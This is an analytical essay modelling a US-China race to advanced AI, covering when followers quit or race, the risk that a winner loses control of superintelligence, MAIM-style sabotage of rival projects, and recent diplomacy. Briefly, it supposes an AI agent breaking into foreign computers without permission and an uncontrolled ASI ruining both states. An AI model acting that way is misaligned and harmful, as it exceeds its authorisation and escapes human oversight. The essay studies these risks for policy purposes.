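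In this example the loser ends up where it started, apart from the 20 it spent. People who say that losing the AI race would be a catastrophe are assuming a large loser penalty, which means the loser ends up much worse off than before the race. Such a penalty can drive a weak state out of the race if quitting avoids the penalty, or keep it racing if quitting does not.

### What quitting saves

Let *p* be the follower's chance of winning if it races, *V* the value of winning and *c* the cost of racing. Let *L* be the harm it suffers if it races and loses, and *E* the harm it suffers if it quits and the other state wins. Racing is then worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c* on average, and quitting is worth −*E*. The follower does at least as well by racing if

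*p*(*V* + *L*) ≥ *c* + *L* − *E*

The table shows how good the follower's chances have to be for it to keep racing when *V* is 100 and *c* is 20. These numbers are made up to show how the rule works, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Harm from racing and losing (*L*) | Harm from quitting (*E*) | Chance of winning needed to keep racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 percent |
| 400 | 400 | 4 percent |
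| 400 | 320 | 20 percent |
| 400 | 0 | 84 percent |
| gain of 60 | gain of 60 | 50 percent |

If the follower will lose 400 when the leader wins, even if the follower has quit the race, a 4 percent chance of winning is enough to keep it racing. Winning would bring the prize of 100 and avoid the loss of 400, so 500 is at stake instead of 100. A state that believes the winner will gain a decisive military advantage is in this position, because a leader that could defeat anyone could subjugate a state that had quit as easily as one that had kept racing.

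If quitting avoids the whole penalty, the same 400 instead pushes the follower to quit, and the follower needs an 84 percent chance of winning to keep racing. Quitting could avoid the penalty if the leader attacked or sabotaged only states still trying to overtake it. A severe penalty for losing therefore keeps followers racing only if they can't escape it by quitting.

If quitting avoids even part of the penalty, the state may be no more willing to race than it would be with no penalty. In the third row, quitting avoids 80 of the 400, and the threshold is back at 20 percent. In general, a penalty makes a follower more willing to race only if the share of it that quitting avoids is less than *c*/*V*, which is a fifth here.

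In the last row, even the loser gains, because the winner's technology spreads and the follower copies it cheaply. The follower ends up 60 better off than before the race, minus what it spent on racing, and a state that quit gets the same 60. Winning would add only 40 more, so the follower needs at least an even chance of winning to justify spending 20. Easy copying can therefore discourage a state from racing even when it is quite capable of competing.

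But a state that stops building frontier models may also get worse at copying them, because it loses engineers and experience. If a state that races and loses gains 60 from fast following, and one that quits gains only 40, the extra 20 covers the whole cost of racing, and the follower should race even with no chance of winning. This could be reason enough for China to continue, whatever it thinks of its chances.

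A state may race even when it expects to end up worse off. Suppose the follower has a 10 percent chance of winning, and the penalty is 400 whether it loses the race or quits. Racing leaves it 370 worse off on average and quitting leaves it 400 worse off, so it races, though it would much prefer that there were no race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find something similar among companies. In their model, once the market is large enough, firms race to AGI even though they can expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

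### Low stakes, a late start and high costs

The rule treats the follower's chance of winning as fixed, but the follower can raise it by spending more, and its rival can respond. The standard model of this is an all-pay auction, in which two sides bid, the higher bidder gets the prize, and both pay what they bid. This resembles a race because the loser doesn't get its research budget back.

Neither side can settle on a fixed bid. If the follower always bid 30, the leader would bid 31, and the follower would then do better to bid nothing. In equilibrium both sides choose their bids at random, and a follower at a disadvantage sometimes bids nothing. How often it bids nothing is a measure of how discouraged it is.

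Suppose the loser also suffers a penalty, even if it bid nothing. The penalty's effect depends on why the follower is behind. The table again uses invented numbers, and winning is worth 100 to both sides in every row except the first.

| Follower's disadvantage | Chance it drops out with no penalty | Chance it drops out with a penalty of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning is worth only 50 to it | 50 percent | 10 percent |
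| The leader has a head start worth 50 | 50 percent | 10 percent |
| The leader has a head start worth 150 | 100 percent | 30 percent |
| Each unit of progress costs it twice as much | 50 percent | 50 percent |

The penalty offsets unequal valuations because it adds the same amount to both sides' stakes. If the leader has 100 to gain and the follower 50, a penalty of 400 raises their stakes to 500 and 450, which are almost equal. For a penalty of *L*, the follower's chance of dropping out is the difference between the valuations, 50, divided by (100 + *L*).

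A fixed head start likewise deters the follower less as losing gets worse. If the follower would have to spend 150 just to draw level, it won't try for a prize of 100, but it usually will when 500 is at stake. The chance that it drops out is the head start divided by the total at stake, 100 + *L*, up to a maximum of 100 percent.

When both states have more to lose, they spend more on racing, but the follower doesn't stay in the race more often. Suppose a unit of progress costs the leader 1 and the follower 2. A stake of 100 justifies up to 100 units for the leader and 50 for the follower, and a stake of 500 justifies up to 500 and 250. The follower's limit is half the leader's in both cases, so it drops out just as often. When it does compete, both states spend up to five times as much at the higher stake.

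America's existing data centres give it a head start over China, and chip controls raise the cost of each further step for Chinese companies. If better AI makes AI research cheaper, being ahead also lowers the leader's costs. Warnings about coming second may therefore do less to keep China in the race than the size of the supposed penalty would suggest.

The auction leaves out luck, since the higher bidder always wins. It also leaves out the possibility that winning the race ends in disaster for everyone.

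### When the winner may lose control

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the possibility that the winner loses control of its ASI. It presents the KU Leuven model that The New Indian Express's columnist discussed. In the model, each of two states either races towards ASI or pauses to make it as safe as possible. A state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its ASI, with ruinous results for both states, while a state that wins after pausing faces no such danger.

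Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 respondents gave a disaster of this size at least a 10 percent chance. These answers are reason enough to include the danger in a model, but they are weak support for any exact figure.

The payoffs depend on the winner's advantage, *W*, and the harm from uncontrolled ASI, *C*. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*. The loser does as well as the winner if *W* is 0 and gets nothing if *W* is 1. (The disputes over military and economic dominance are about whether *W* is high in reality.) If ASI is uncontrolled, both states get −*C*, and *C* can be greater than 1.

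The leader's capability exceeds the follower's by a gap, Δ, and a parameter σ sets how much luck matters. When both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ))

With Δ and σ both at 0.2, the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning and the follower has a 27 percent chance. A state that races cuts corners on safety to move faster. If only the follower races, its chance rises to 44 percent, and if only the leader does, the follower's chance falls to 15 percent.

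Suppose that *W* is 1 and the leader is racing. If the follower races too, it wins without a catastrophe 23 percent of the time. If it pauses, that figure is 15 percent, so pausing lowers its chance of a safe win by about 8 percentage points. Pausing also lowers the chance of a catastrophe, but only by about 2 points, from 15 to 13 percent, because the leader will probably win and is taking the same risk. Pausing therefore makes sense only if *C* is greater than about 3.6.

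Pausing is easier for the follower to justify if the leader pauses too. Racing against a pausing leader would raise the follower's chance of a safe win from 27 to 37 percent, but it would also raise the chance of a catastrophe from zero to 6.6 percent. The follower should pause if *C* is greater than about 1.6.

| What the leader does | Follower pauses if *W* = 1 and *C* exceeds | Follower pauses if *W* = 0.5 and *C* exceeds |
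|---|---|---|
| Races | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Pauses | 1.6 | 0.3 |

Halving the winner's advantage therefore lowers the follower's thresholds a great deal. The thresholds also depend on luck. If σ falls to 0.1, cutting corners decides the outcome more reliably, and the thresholds with *W* at 1 rise from 3.6 to about 16 against a racing leader and from 1.6 to about 3.6 against a pausing one.

Together, the two states' thresholds define four cases, which Roussel and colleagues call strategic worlds. The next table uses their formulas with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.2.

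| World | *C* if the states are equal | *C* if the gap is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption: both race | below 0.8 | below 0.7 |
| Trust: both race or both pause, depending on what each expects | 0.8 to 2.2 | does not occur |
| Subversion: the leader pauses and the follower races | does not occur | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| Safe Harmony: both pause | above 2.2 | above 1.6 |

With a gap of 0.2, the threshold of 3.6 does not matter if both governments see the situation the same way. A leader that puts *C* above 0.7 pauses whatever the follower does, so the follower can expect the leader to pause and should pause too once *C* passes 1.6. The 3.6 threshold applies only if the leader keeps racing, perhaps because it takes the danger less seriously.

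The leader is more willing to pause than the follower, the reverse of the discouragement effect. It will probably win a slow contest, so cutting corners gains it little. The follower has more to gain from taking that risk, and in this model doing so costs no money. Even with almost no hope of winning, a follower facing a racing leader would keep racing until *C* reached about 5.3. Adding a realistic budget would change that, because a state with a tiny chance of winning would soon decide that the chance wasn't worth the money.

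In this model, a follower that pauses still has some chance of getting ASI first. Even when both states pause, one of them wins, so the model fits careful development better than the moratorium that Roussel and colleagues discuss. With *W* at 1 and a gap of 0.2, a mutual pause gives the follower a 73 percent chance of losing everything at stake in the race, whereas a real freeze would leave it where it is. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, but the formula always produces a winner.

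### What the loser gets in other models

In RAND's model, the state that loses the race still gets some of the benefit of AGI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that exactly one of two equally placed countries will develop AGI. That country gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller but positive amount, *B*, as the technology spreads to it. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, the expected harm from riskier AGI.

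A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates still has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than one half. Both countries then accelerate whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did, as long as

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger than the left side, neither state wants to accelerate first, but each would still follow if the other did, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

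As in the quitting rule, the result depends on the difference in value between first and second place. Suppose that *A* is 100 and *x* is 30 percent. If the second country gets 60, the dilemma disappears once *c* exceeds 8. If it gets nothing, *c* has to exceed 20. A penalty of 400 for the loser would raise the threshold to 100, although the model assumes that *B* is positive. If second place were worth more than first, neither country would have a reason to accelerate.

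Abraham and colleagues' model can't produce discouragement because its countries are equally strong and can't quit. Even a country that chooses the baseline pace is still trying to develop AGI. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real countries might face different payoffs, perceive the risks differently, or concentrate on adopting AI instead of inventing it.

In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose whether to accelerate in each round until AGI arrives, and they earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose accelerating brings a net gain of 3 if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, neither country accelerates as long as steady development earns about 0.3 more per round than racing ahead alone. If the chance is 50 percent, steady development has to earn 3 more. Restraint is therefore harder when AGI seems close. It may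 also be hard well before then, since a company that releases better models sooner usually earns more.

Root (2026) reaches a bleaker result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Cooperation between the United States and China would bring the most economic growth, but the two end up sabotaging each other. Both lose growth because of this sabotage, not because either came second. Root finds that repeating the game makes things worse, while Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can support restraint if the countries care enough about future returns and can punish cheating. The possibility of "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes adds to the instability. Root thinks that mounting existential risks could eventually create conditions for cooperation.

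The prisoner's dilemma changes if both states can really stop, so that nobody gets AGI. Then there is no loser as long as both keep to the agreement, and the size of the loser penalty doesn't affect whether a state gains by breaking it. Suppose winning is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −900, and anyone who builds AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing one. Building it alone is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 900, or −100, so neither state would break the agreement even if it were sure of winning. With these stakes, a state gains by cheating only if the chance of a catastrophe is below 10 percent.

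The penalty for losing matters once a state doubts that its rival has stopped. If both states have an even chance in a race, a state that holds back while the other builds gives up 40 with no penalty and 200 with a penalty of 400. If both hold back, it saves 100. So without the penalty, a state should hold back if it is at least 29 percent sure that its rival will too, but with the penalty it has to be 67 percent sure. A follower with only a 20 percent chance of winning would need to be 44 percent sure, because it gains less from racing. *The Manhattan Trap* reaches a similar conclusion, that a state would race only if it expected its rival to. A freeze is still worthwhile when states fear losing, but inspection and verification become much more important.

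### Finding out how far apart they are

A state that is behind may not know whether the gap is months or years. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models what changes when it finds out. States in the model trade safety for speed, and the winner's choice determines the risk of a disaster. They compete less if they learn they are far apart, but if they learn they are close, they cut safety drastically because a small gain in speed could decide the race.

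The leader accounts for much of the first effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues put capability and safety on the same scale, so adding 0.1 of safety lowers a state's performance by 0.1. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − η, where η is the enmity between the states, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. In the extreme case where the state with the better performance always wins, the leader sets its safety at Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1, and the follower sets its own at 1 − η times the leader's level.

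With η at 0.9 and a gap of 0.09, the leader's technology has a 10 percent chance of working safely and the follower's has a 1 percent chance. With a gap of 0.9, the leader's is completely safe, while the follower's still has only a 10 percent chance. So a bitter rival that is hopelessly behind keeps taking enormous risks, but this does no harm because it doesn't win. When luck plays a larger part, a reckless follower might win, so its behaviour matters more.

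Emery-Xu and colleagues note that states far behind sometimes give up on the prize, but in their model every state races with whatever capability it has. They suggest that if states could choose how much to spend, some might do best to stay out. The quitting rule supports the same conclusion, provided that staying out isn't much worse than losing.

If small leads decide the race, it is more dangerous for states to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own, but this openness is usually safer when luck plays a larger part. The United States and China can see each other's progress fairly well, because companies publish test scores and sell their models. Those scores put China months behind, not decades, so openness is more likely to encourage cutting corners on safety than giving up.

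The paper also proposes that leaders share technology with states that are far behind, or pay them, so that they don't race. Under the rule, this makes quitting less harmful. It could be expensive if the follower is badly frightened. With a penalty of 400 either way, a follower with a 20 percent chance of winning would need a benefit worth 80 to quit, four times its cost of racing. The follower would also have to believe that the leader would keep providing the benefit after winning.

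### Believed costs

A government has to decide whether to keep racing before it knows how much losing would harm it, so it acts on its own estimate. The United States built missiles rapidly after 1958, when its air force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to take up atomic research, later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues use both cases to show how mistaken beliefs about a rival can start or speed up a race.

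A government that misjudges the loser penalty may race when it should quit, or quit when it should race. Take a follower with a 10 percent chance of winning, a prize of 100 and a racing cost of 20. If it believes it will lose 400 if the leader wins, whether or not it races, it will race. If the penalty is actually zero, racing leaves it 10 worse off on average than quitting. If the penalty is 400 but the follower believes it is zero, it will quit and end up 30 worse off on average than if it had raced.

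The second mistake does more harm, so a doubtful government may still choose to race. With these numbers, it should race if it thinks there is at least a one in four chance that the penalty of 400 is real. Sceptics would therefore have to show that a ruinous defeat is unlikely, not merely unproven. The calculation changes if racing also risks a catastrophe for everyone, because a government that races on a false belief about the penalty could then lose much more than its research budget.

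Roussel and colleagues think beliefs about this catastrophe are shifting in favour of restraint. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Later that year, 28 countries signed a declaration that raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

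This shows that concern has spread among researchers and the public, mostly in Western countries. It is weaker evidence of how a government weighs a catastrophe against losing to its rival. In the model, *C* measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning, so growing fear of AI favours a pause only if the fear of coming second doesn't grow as fast. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might revive the Cold War reasoning of "Better dead than Red". If *W* is 1, a follower that considers defeat as bad as extinction would put *C* at zero. With σ and the gap both at 0.2, it would race whatever the leader did.

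The leader influences these beliefs, sometimes to its own disadvantage. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is now racing to superintelligence, but they think it could feel forced to if it accepts the American account of a race. When American officials say that the winner will take everything, they increase how much Beijing expects to lose if America wins. If Beijing also concludes that quitting would not spare it that loss, such statements give it a reason to stay in a race it might otherwise have considered not worth running.

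## What states that are behind have done

In November 2012 Xi Jinping, who had just become China's leader, told Communist Party members to remember that backwardness invites attack and that only development makes a country strong. He was visiting an exhibition on China's history since the Opium Wars, when British steamships defeated a navy of wooden junks. Stalin made much the same argument in 1931 to defend his rush to build heavy industry.

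The slogan suggests Beijing would readily believe that a technological lead can end in domination. But nineteenth-century China was generations behind Britain in industry, so its experience is a poor guide to how much a state would lose by being six months behind in AI.

A government's spending is usually better evidence of its beliefs than its slogans, but it can also mislead. If a country's companies earn enough from AI to cover their costs, they will keep building models whatever anyone thinks about losing the race. A state may also expect losing to be disastrous and still stop competing, because it can't afford to continue or because its chance of winning is too small to justify the expense, as the quitting rule implies. The most revealing choices are those that make sense under one belief about losing but not another, and there are few of them.

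### China's push for wide use

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI Plus plan in August 2025. The plan sets adoption targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, and it promotes the use of AI in industry, farming, health care, education and government. China could meet these adoption targets with models that are months behind America's.

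China's armed forces are also buying AI widely. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model*, from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes China's military AI as an adoption contest more than a technology contest. It cites a Georgetown University study of 2,857 AI contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and defence institutes were the main suppliers, but a growing number of less traditional suppliers also won contracts. The contracts don't show how well the systems work.

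The United States, which leads the race, is also trying to adopt AI widely, so a state that does this has not necessarily given up on the frontier. The American military's new AI strategy has seven lead projects, and each military department, command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three of its own to follow them. Its officials also want new commercial models in use within 30 days.

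### Evidence that China wants the frontier too

In 2017 China's State Council said the country should become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of AGI. At a Politburo study session two years later, Xi asked for AI research strongly oriented towards applications, but also told officials to face up to the gaps and redouble their efforts.

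Chinese companies are more explicit. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told its annual conference in September 2025 that AGI would be only a beginning and the ultimate goal was ASI. He said AI would first learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself until it surpassed them. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, and Wu said it would spend more.

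Wu's speech is good evidence that a large Chinese company takes superintelligence seriously, and weaker evidence that the Chinese government does. Alibaba rents out computing power, so forecasting that everyone will soon need far more of it also promotes its business. American companies have made similar forecasts for similar reasons.

The Chinese state has invested heavily in chips. In May 2024 it set up its third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), nearly six times as much as it put into an AI investment fund the following January. In October 2025, in its proposals for the next five-year plan, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in semiconductors and several other technologies. But phones, cars and missiles also need chips, and a country that wanted only to use AI everywhere would need many of them too, so the spending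 would make sense even if nobody in Beijing believed in ASI.

China's treatment of American chips is more informative. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200. US Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that China had ordered few of them because it was building its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. A year earlier, Reuters reported that the Chinese government was telling state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips.

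Turning down H200s slows Chinese AI now in exchange for independence later, which suggests that Beijing expects a long contest and worries more about being cut off than about being a few months late. A government that expected the next two years to decide the race would buy every H200 it could get. But Chinese companies may instead have preferred to rent better chips in foreign data centres, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November. Bessent also has a reason to stress the lack of orders, since it makes American permission to sell the chips look harmless.

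### Whether open release is a follower's strategy

Giving a model away is easier for a company that couldn't have charged much for it. It also suits a company with few chips, because customers run the model on their own hardware. Every user who switches to a free model takes revenue from the leader, and the follower may gain influence over the tools and standards that other countries adopt. These reasons all apply to the Chinese companies, and China's AI Plus plan encourages open-source development.

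Meta, too, published its models' weights while it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, before its move towards closed models.

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, gave a different explanation in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said that keeping a disruptive technology closed protects it only briefly, and that DeepSeek's reasons for publishing were more cultural than commercial. He may well mean it, but the evidence would be stronger if DeepSeek took the lead and still published its best model.

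On the day Wu described his path to ASI, Alibaba presented its largest model, Qwen3-Max, and kept the weights private. This suggests that Chinese companies would partly abandon open release if they got ahead. Their open releases are weak evidence of how much they fear coming second, because releasing models openly makes commercial sense whether or not they fear it.

### Four states further back

The European Union, Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates all spend public money on AI, but none spends enough to build its own frontier model.

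The European Union mostly pools computing power. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, of which private investors had pledged €150 billion. It set aside €20 billion for a few "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Alibaba alone promised more than twice that amount in the same month. The EU also supports OpenEuroLLM, a family of open models, but the project's 20 organisations share only €37.4 million. The French company Mistral is the closest Europe has to a frontier developer, and it relies mainly on private money. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from ASML.

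John Gong, an economist in Beijing, says that Europe lacks the capital, staff and energy for the most advanced AI but does not want to be left out of decisions about governing it. *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, from Elbalad News, relays his remarks from the South China Morning Post. On his account, the EU stays out of the race because it lacks the means, regardless of how harmful its leaders think losing would be.

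In April 2023 the British government gave £100 million to a taskforce meant to build national capability in large AI models. By November the taskforce had become the institute now called AISI, which tests models that others build. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Britain has in effect stopped competing to build the best general-purpose model, and offers its skill at testing in return for early access to models.

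British spending also shows how hard it is to infer beliefs from budgets. In August 2024 a new government shelved an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying that the previous government had never funded it. In June 2025 it revived the project with up to £750 million and promised up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies. Ministers had shelved the project because they were short of money, not because they thought losing the AI race was harmless, so reviving it did not mean they had changed their minds.

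India pays for its own model and seeks access to American ones. In March 2024 its cabinet approved about $1.25 billion over five years for AI, with the largest share going to computing power. The government later chose Sarvam, a company in Bengaluru, to build a national model and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia chips. In February 2026 Sarvam presented a model with 105 billion parameters; Kimi K3 has about 27 times as many. Sarvam's model is designed for Indian languages, which foreign developers may neglect. India could still use it if the US government cut off access to American models again, though it is unlikely to find the software flaws that Mythos finds.

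The United Arab Emirates has tried to make itself useful to the leader, the United States, while also developing its own models. A government institute in Abu Dhabi published the Falcon models in 2023, when they were among the best open ones. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States agreed on a site for data centres that could eventually use five gigawatts of power, with OpenAI among the first users. G42, the Emirati company building the site, had already given up its Chinese investments to satisfy Washington. But K2 Think, a model that G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released in September 2025, builds on Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba.

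Hosting American data centres gives the Emirates some protection, because a cutoff would also hurt the American companies that use them. But the chips still need American export licences. The rule of 16 November also increased scrutiny of chip exports to several countries, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

India and the EU are paying to depend less on foreigners, Britain to know what is coming, and the Emirates to be hard to abandon. This spending makes sense if losing the AI race means dependence, but it would not help much against a leader that could conquer anyone. What they spend on is more revealing than their absence from the race, which is almost no evidence of how much they fear losing, because none of the four could have afforded a good chance of coming first.

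### Sabotage

A state that can't win the AI race might try to stop the leader from winning. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the United States and China can already do this to each other. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. Every government can foresee this, so none makes the bid.

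The rival would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as having an insider spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly hack data centres or their power supply, and finally attack them with missiles. To prevent a general war, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree on which steps come first and to build data centres far from cities. They also propose controlling chips and model weights more tightly, so that terrorists can't get them, and making more chips and drones domestically.

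MAIM assumes that losing the race would be close to the worst thing that could happen to a state. On this view, the leader would either dominate its rivals or lose control of an ASI that then threatened everyone, and preventing either outcome would justify a serious risk of war.

Whether a follower should sabotage the leader depends heavily on how much losing would harm it, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose sabotage lowers the chance of losing by 20 percentage points, and a major war would do the follower 1,000 units of harm. If losing would do 400 units, sabotage prevents 80 units of expected harm, so the follower should attempt it only if it adds less than 8 percentage points to the chance of war. If losing would do only 40 units, because the follower would merely end up somewhat poorer, the limit falls to 0.8 points. A follower could rarely be confident that sabotaging a nuclear-armed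 leader would add so little risk.

Sabotage may also fail or gain little time. The United States has several frontier developers, and a follower that feared American ASI would have to stop them all. If it had an 80 percent chance of stopping each of three companies, and the outcomes were independent, it would stop all three about half the time. Even a successful attack might not delay a project for long. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. If each attack on an AI project gained four months, holding the leader back for two years would take six successful attacks, and the leader would be expecting more after the first.

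In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM requires a state to strike first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. The researchers doubt that sabotage would work reliably and worry that attempting it could cause the war it was meant to prevent.

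In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) adds that a government can't easily tell when its rival has gone too far. It can count data centres, but it may miss a better algorithm or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance. It could then lose to a rival whose progress it missed, or start a needless conflict over a project that posed no threat.

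These objections weaken the case that MAIM would be stable, but a frightened government might still attack even if the attack would probably fail. If a state that is behind never sabotages the leader, it may be unable to or afraid of retaliation, so its restraint doesn't prove that it thinks losing is tolerable.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr has since proposed mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. He wants to address the danger that the United States or China will come to believe the other is on the verge of superintelligence. Assurance matters because, as in the previous section's models, a state gains less from holding back when it doubts that its rival will do the same. A resilient state also has less reason to strike first because it can absorb a shock.

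### Bargaining between the United States and China

China and the United States held their first talks on AI under the Trump administration's trade consultations in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry announced the talks. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led them. On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House said that the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and would create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' versions of the statement, which are almost the same, except that the Chinese one calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

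VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into foreign computers without permission would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

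On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The new chip restrictions came six days later. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese outlet UDN.

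Bessent said that the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This was the meeting's most striking result, but the evidence for it is mainly his statement. The Chinese account is vaguer. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said that the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz points out in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It isn't clear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

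In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding, if Bessent describes it correctly, covers many more operations. But it would not stop either state from building a better model, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition. He still thinks American companies must keep their lead because that is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

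A government can accept all of this whether it thinks second place would be an inconvenience or the end of its independence. It gives up little by reporting an accident, and doing so may prevent an accidental war. Accepting a limit on training larger models would be much better evidence of how much a state fears losing, because one that feared losing above all would accept it only with very good verification. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He says the United States leads, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

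China is bargaining over its access to chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" (*Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). China has leverage in rare earths and minerals such as gallium and germanium, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest restrictions. But by mid-November Beijing had not reimposed its broader rare earth controls, a step that would have wrecked the trade truce.

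This suggests that the Chinese government sees falling behind as damaging but manageable. If Chinese leaders thought the chip controls would soon leave them defenceless, the trade truce would be a small thing to give up. But they may also be keeping the truce because they think that time is on their side, or that a trade war would slow their AI even more, so this is only modest evidence of how they see falling behind.

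States further behind in AI ask for a share of the benefits and a say in the rules. China has courted them. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Sharing the technology would repair much of the damage from losing if the harm comes mainly from the winner keeping it to itself. A state that wants better hospitals could reasonably see losing that way, but one that fears invasion would also want a security guarantee.

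The Netherlands has more to bargain with than most states because it is home to ASML, which makes chip-making equipment. The Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting international rules for military AI, and said they would keep talking about export controls. The Dutch minister also opposed an American bill that would tighten restrictions on selling chip-making equipment to China, and insisted that the Netherlands decides its own exports.

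### Surviving the transition whoever leads

RAND's Rideout strategy is for a state that wants to be safe whoever reaches AGI first. The name comes from nuclear planning, where a state that can ride out an attack has less need to launch at the first warning. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply Cold War lessons to AI. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. They don't propose trying to win the race or slow it down.

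This strategy was written for the country that currently leads, but it may suit a follower even better. A runner-up could protect its nuclear command system, spread out its data centres and fix its software before a better foreign model finds the flaws. A state with no frontier developer could take some of the same steps, such as making sure its power grid and hospitals can run without a foreign AI service.

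The strategy assumes that losing can be dangerous but that preparation can reduce the damage. Frelinger and Mueller treat the belief in an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage" as a cause of the dangerous race. Their advice can be useful even if they do not show that this belief is false, but it would fail if ASI could overcome any defence built beforehand.

In the previous section's example, a follower with a 10 percent chance of winning could expect to end up 370 worse off if it raced and 400 worse off if it quit. Suppose it quits and spends the 20 that racing would have cost on resilience, which cuts the loss from 400 to 300. It then ends up 320 worse off, including the 20 it spent. Resilience is a better use of the money than racing only if it cuts the loss by more than an eighth.

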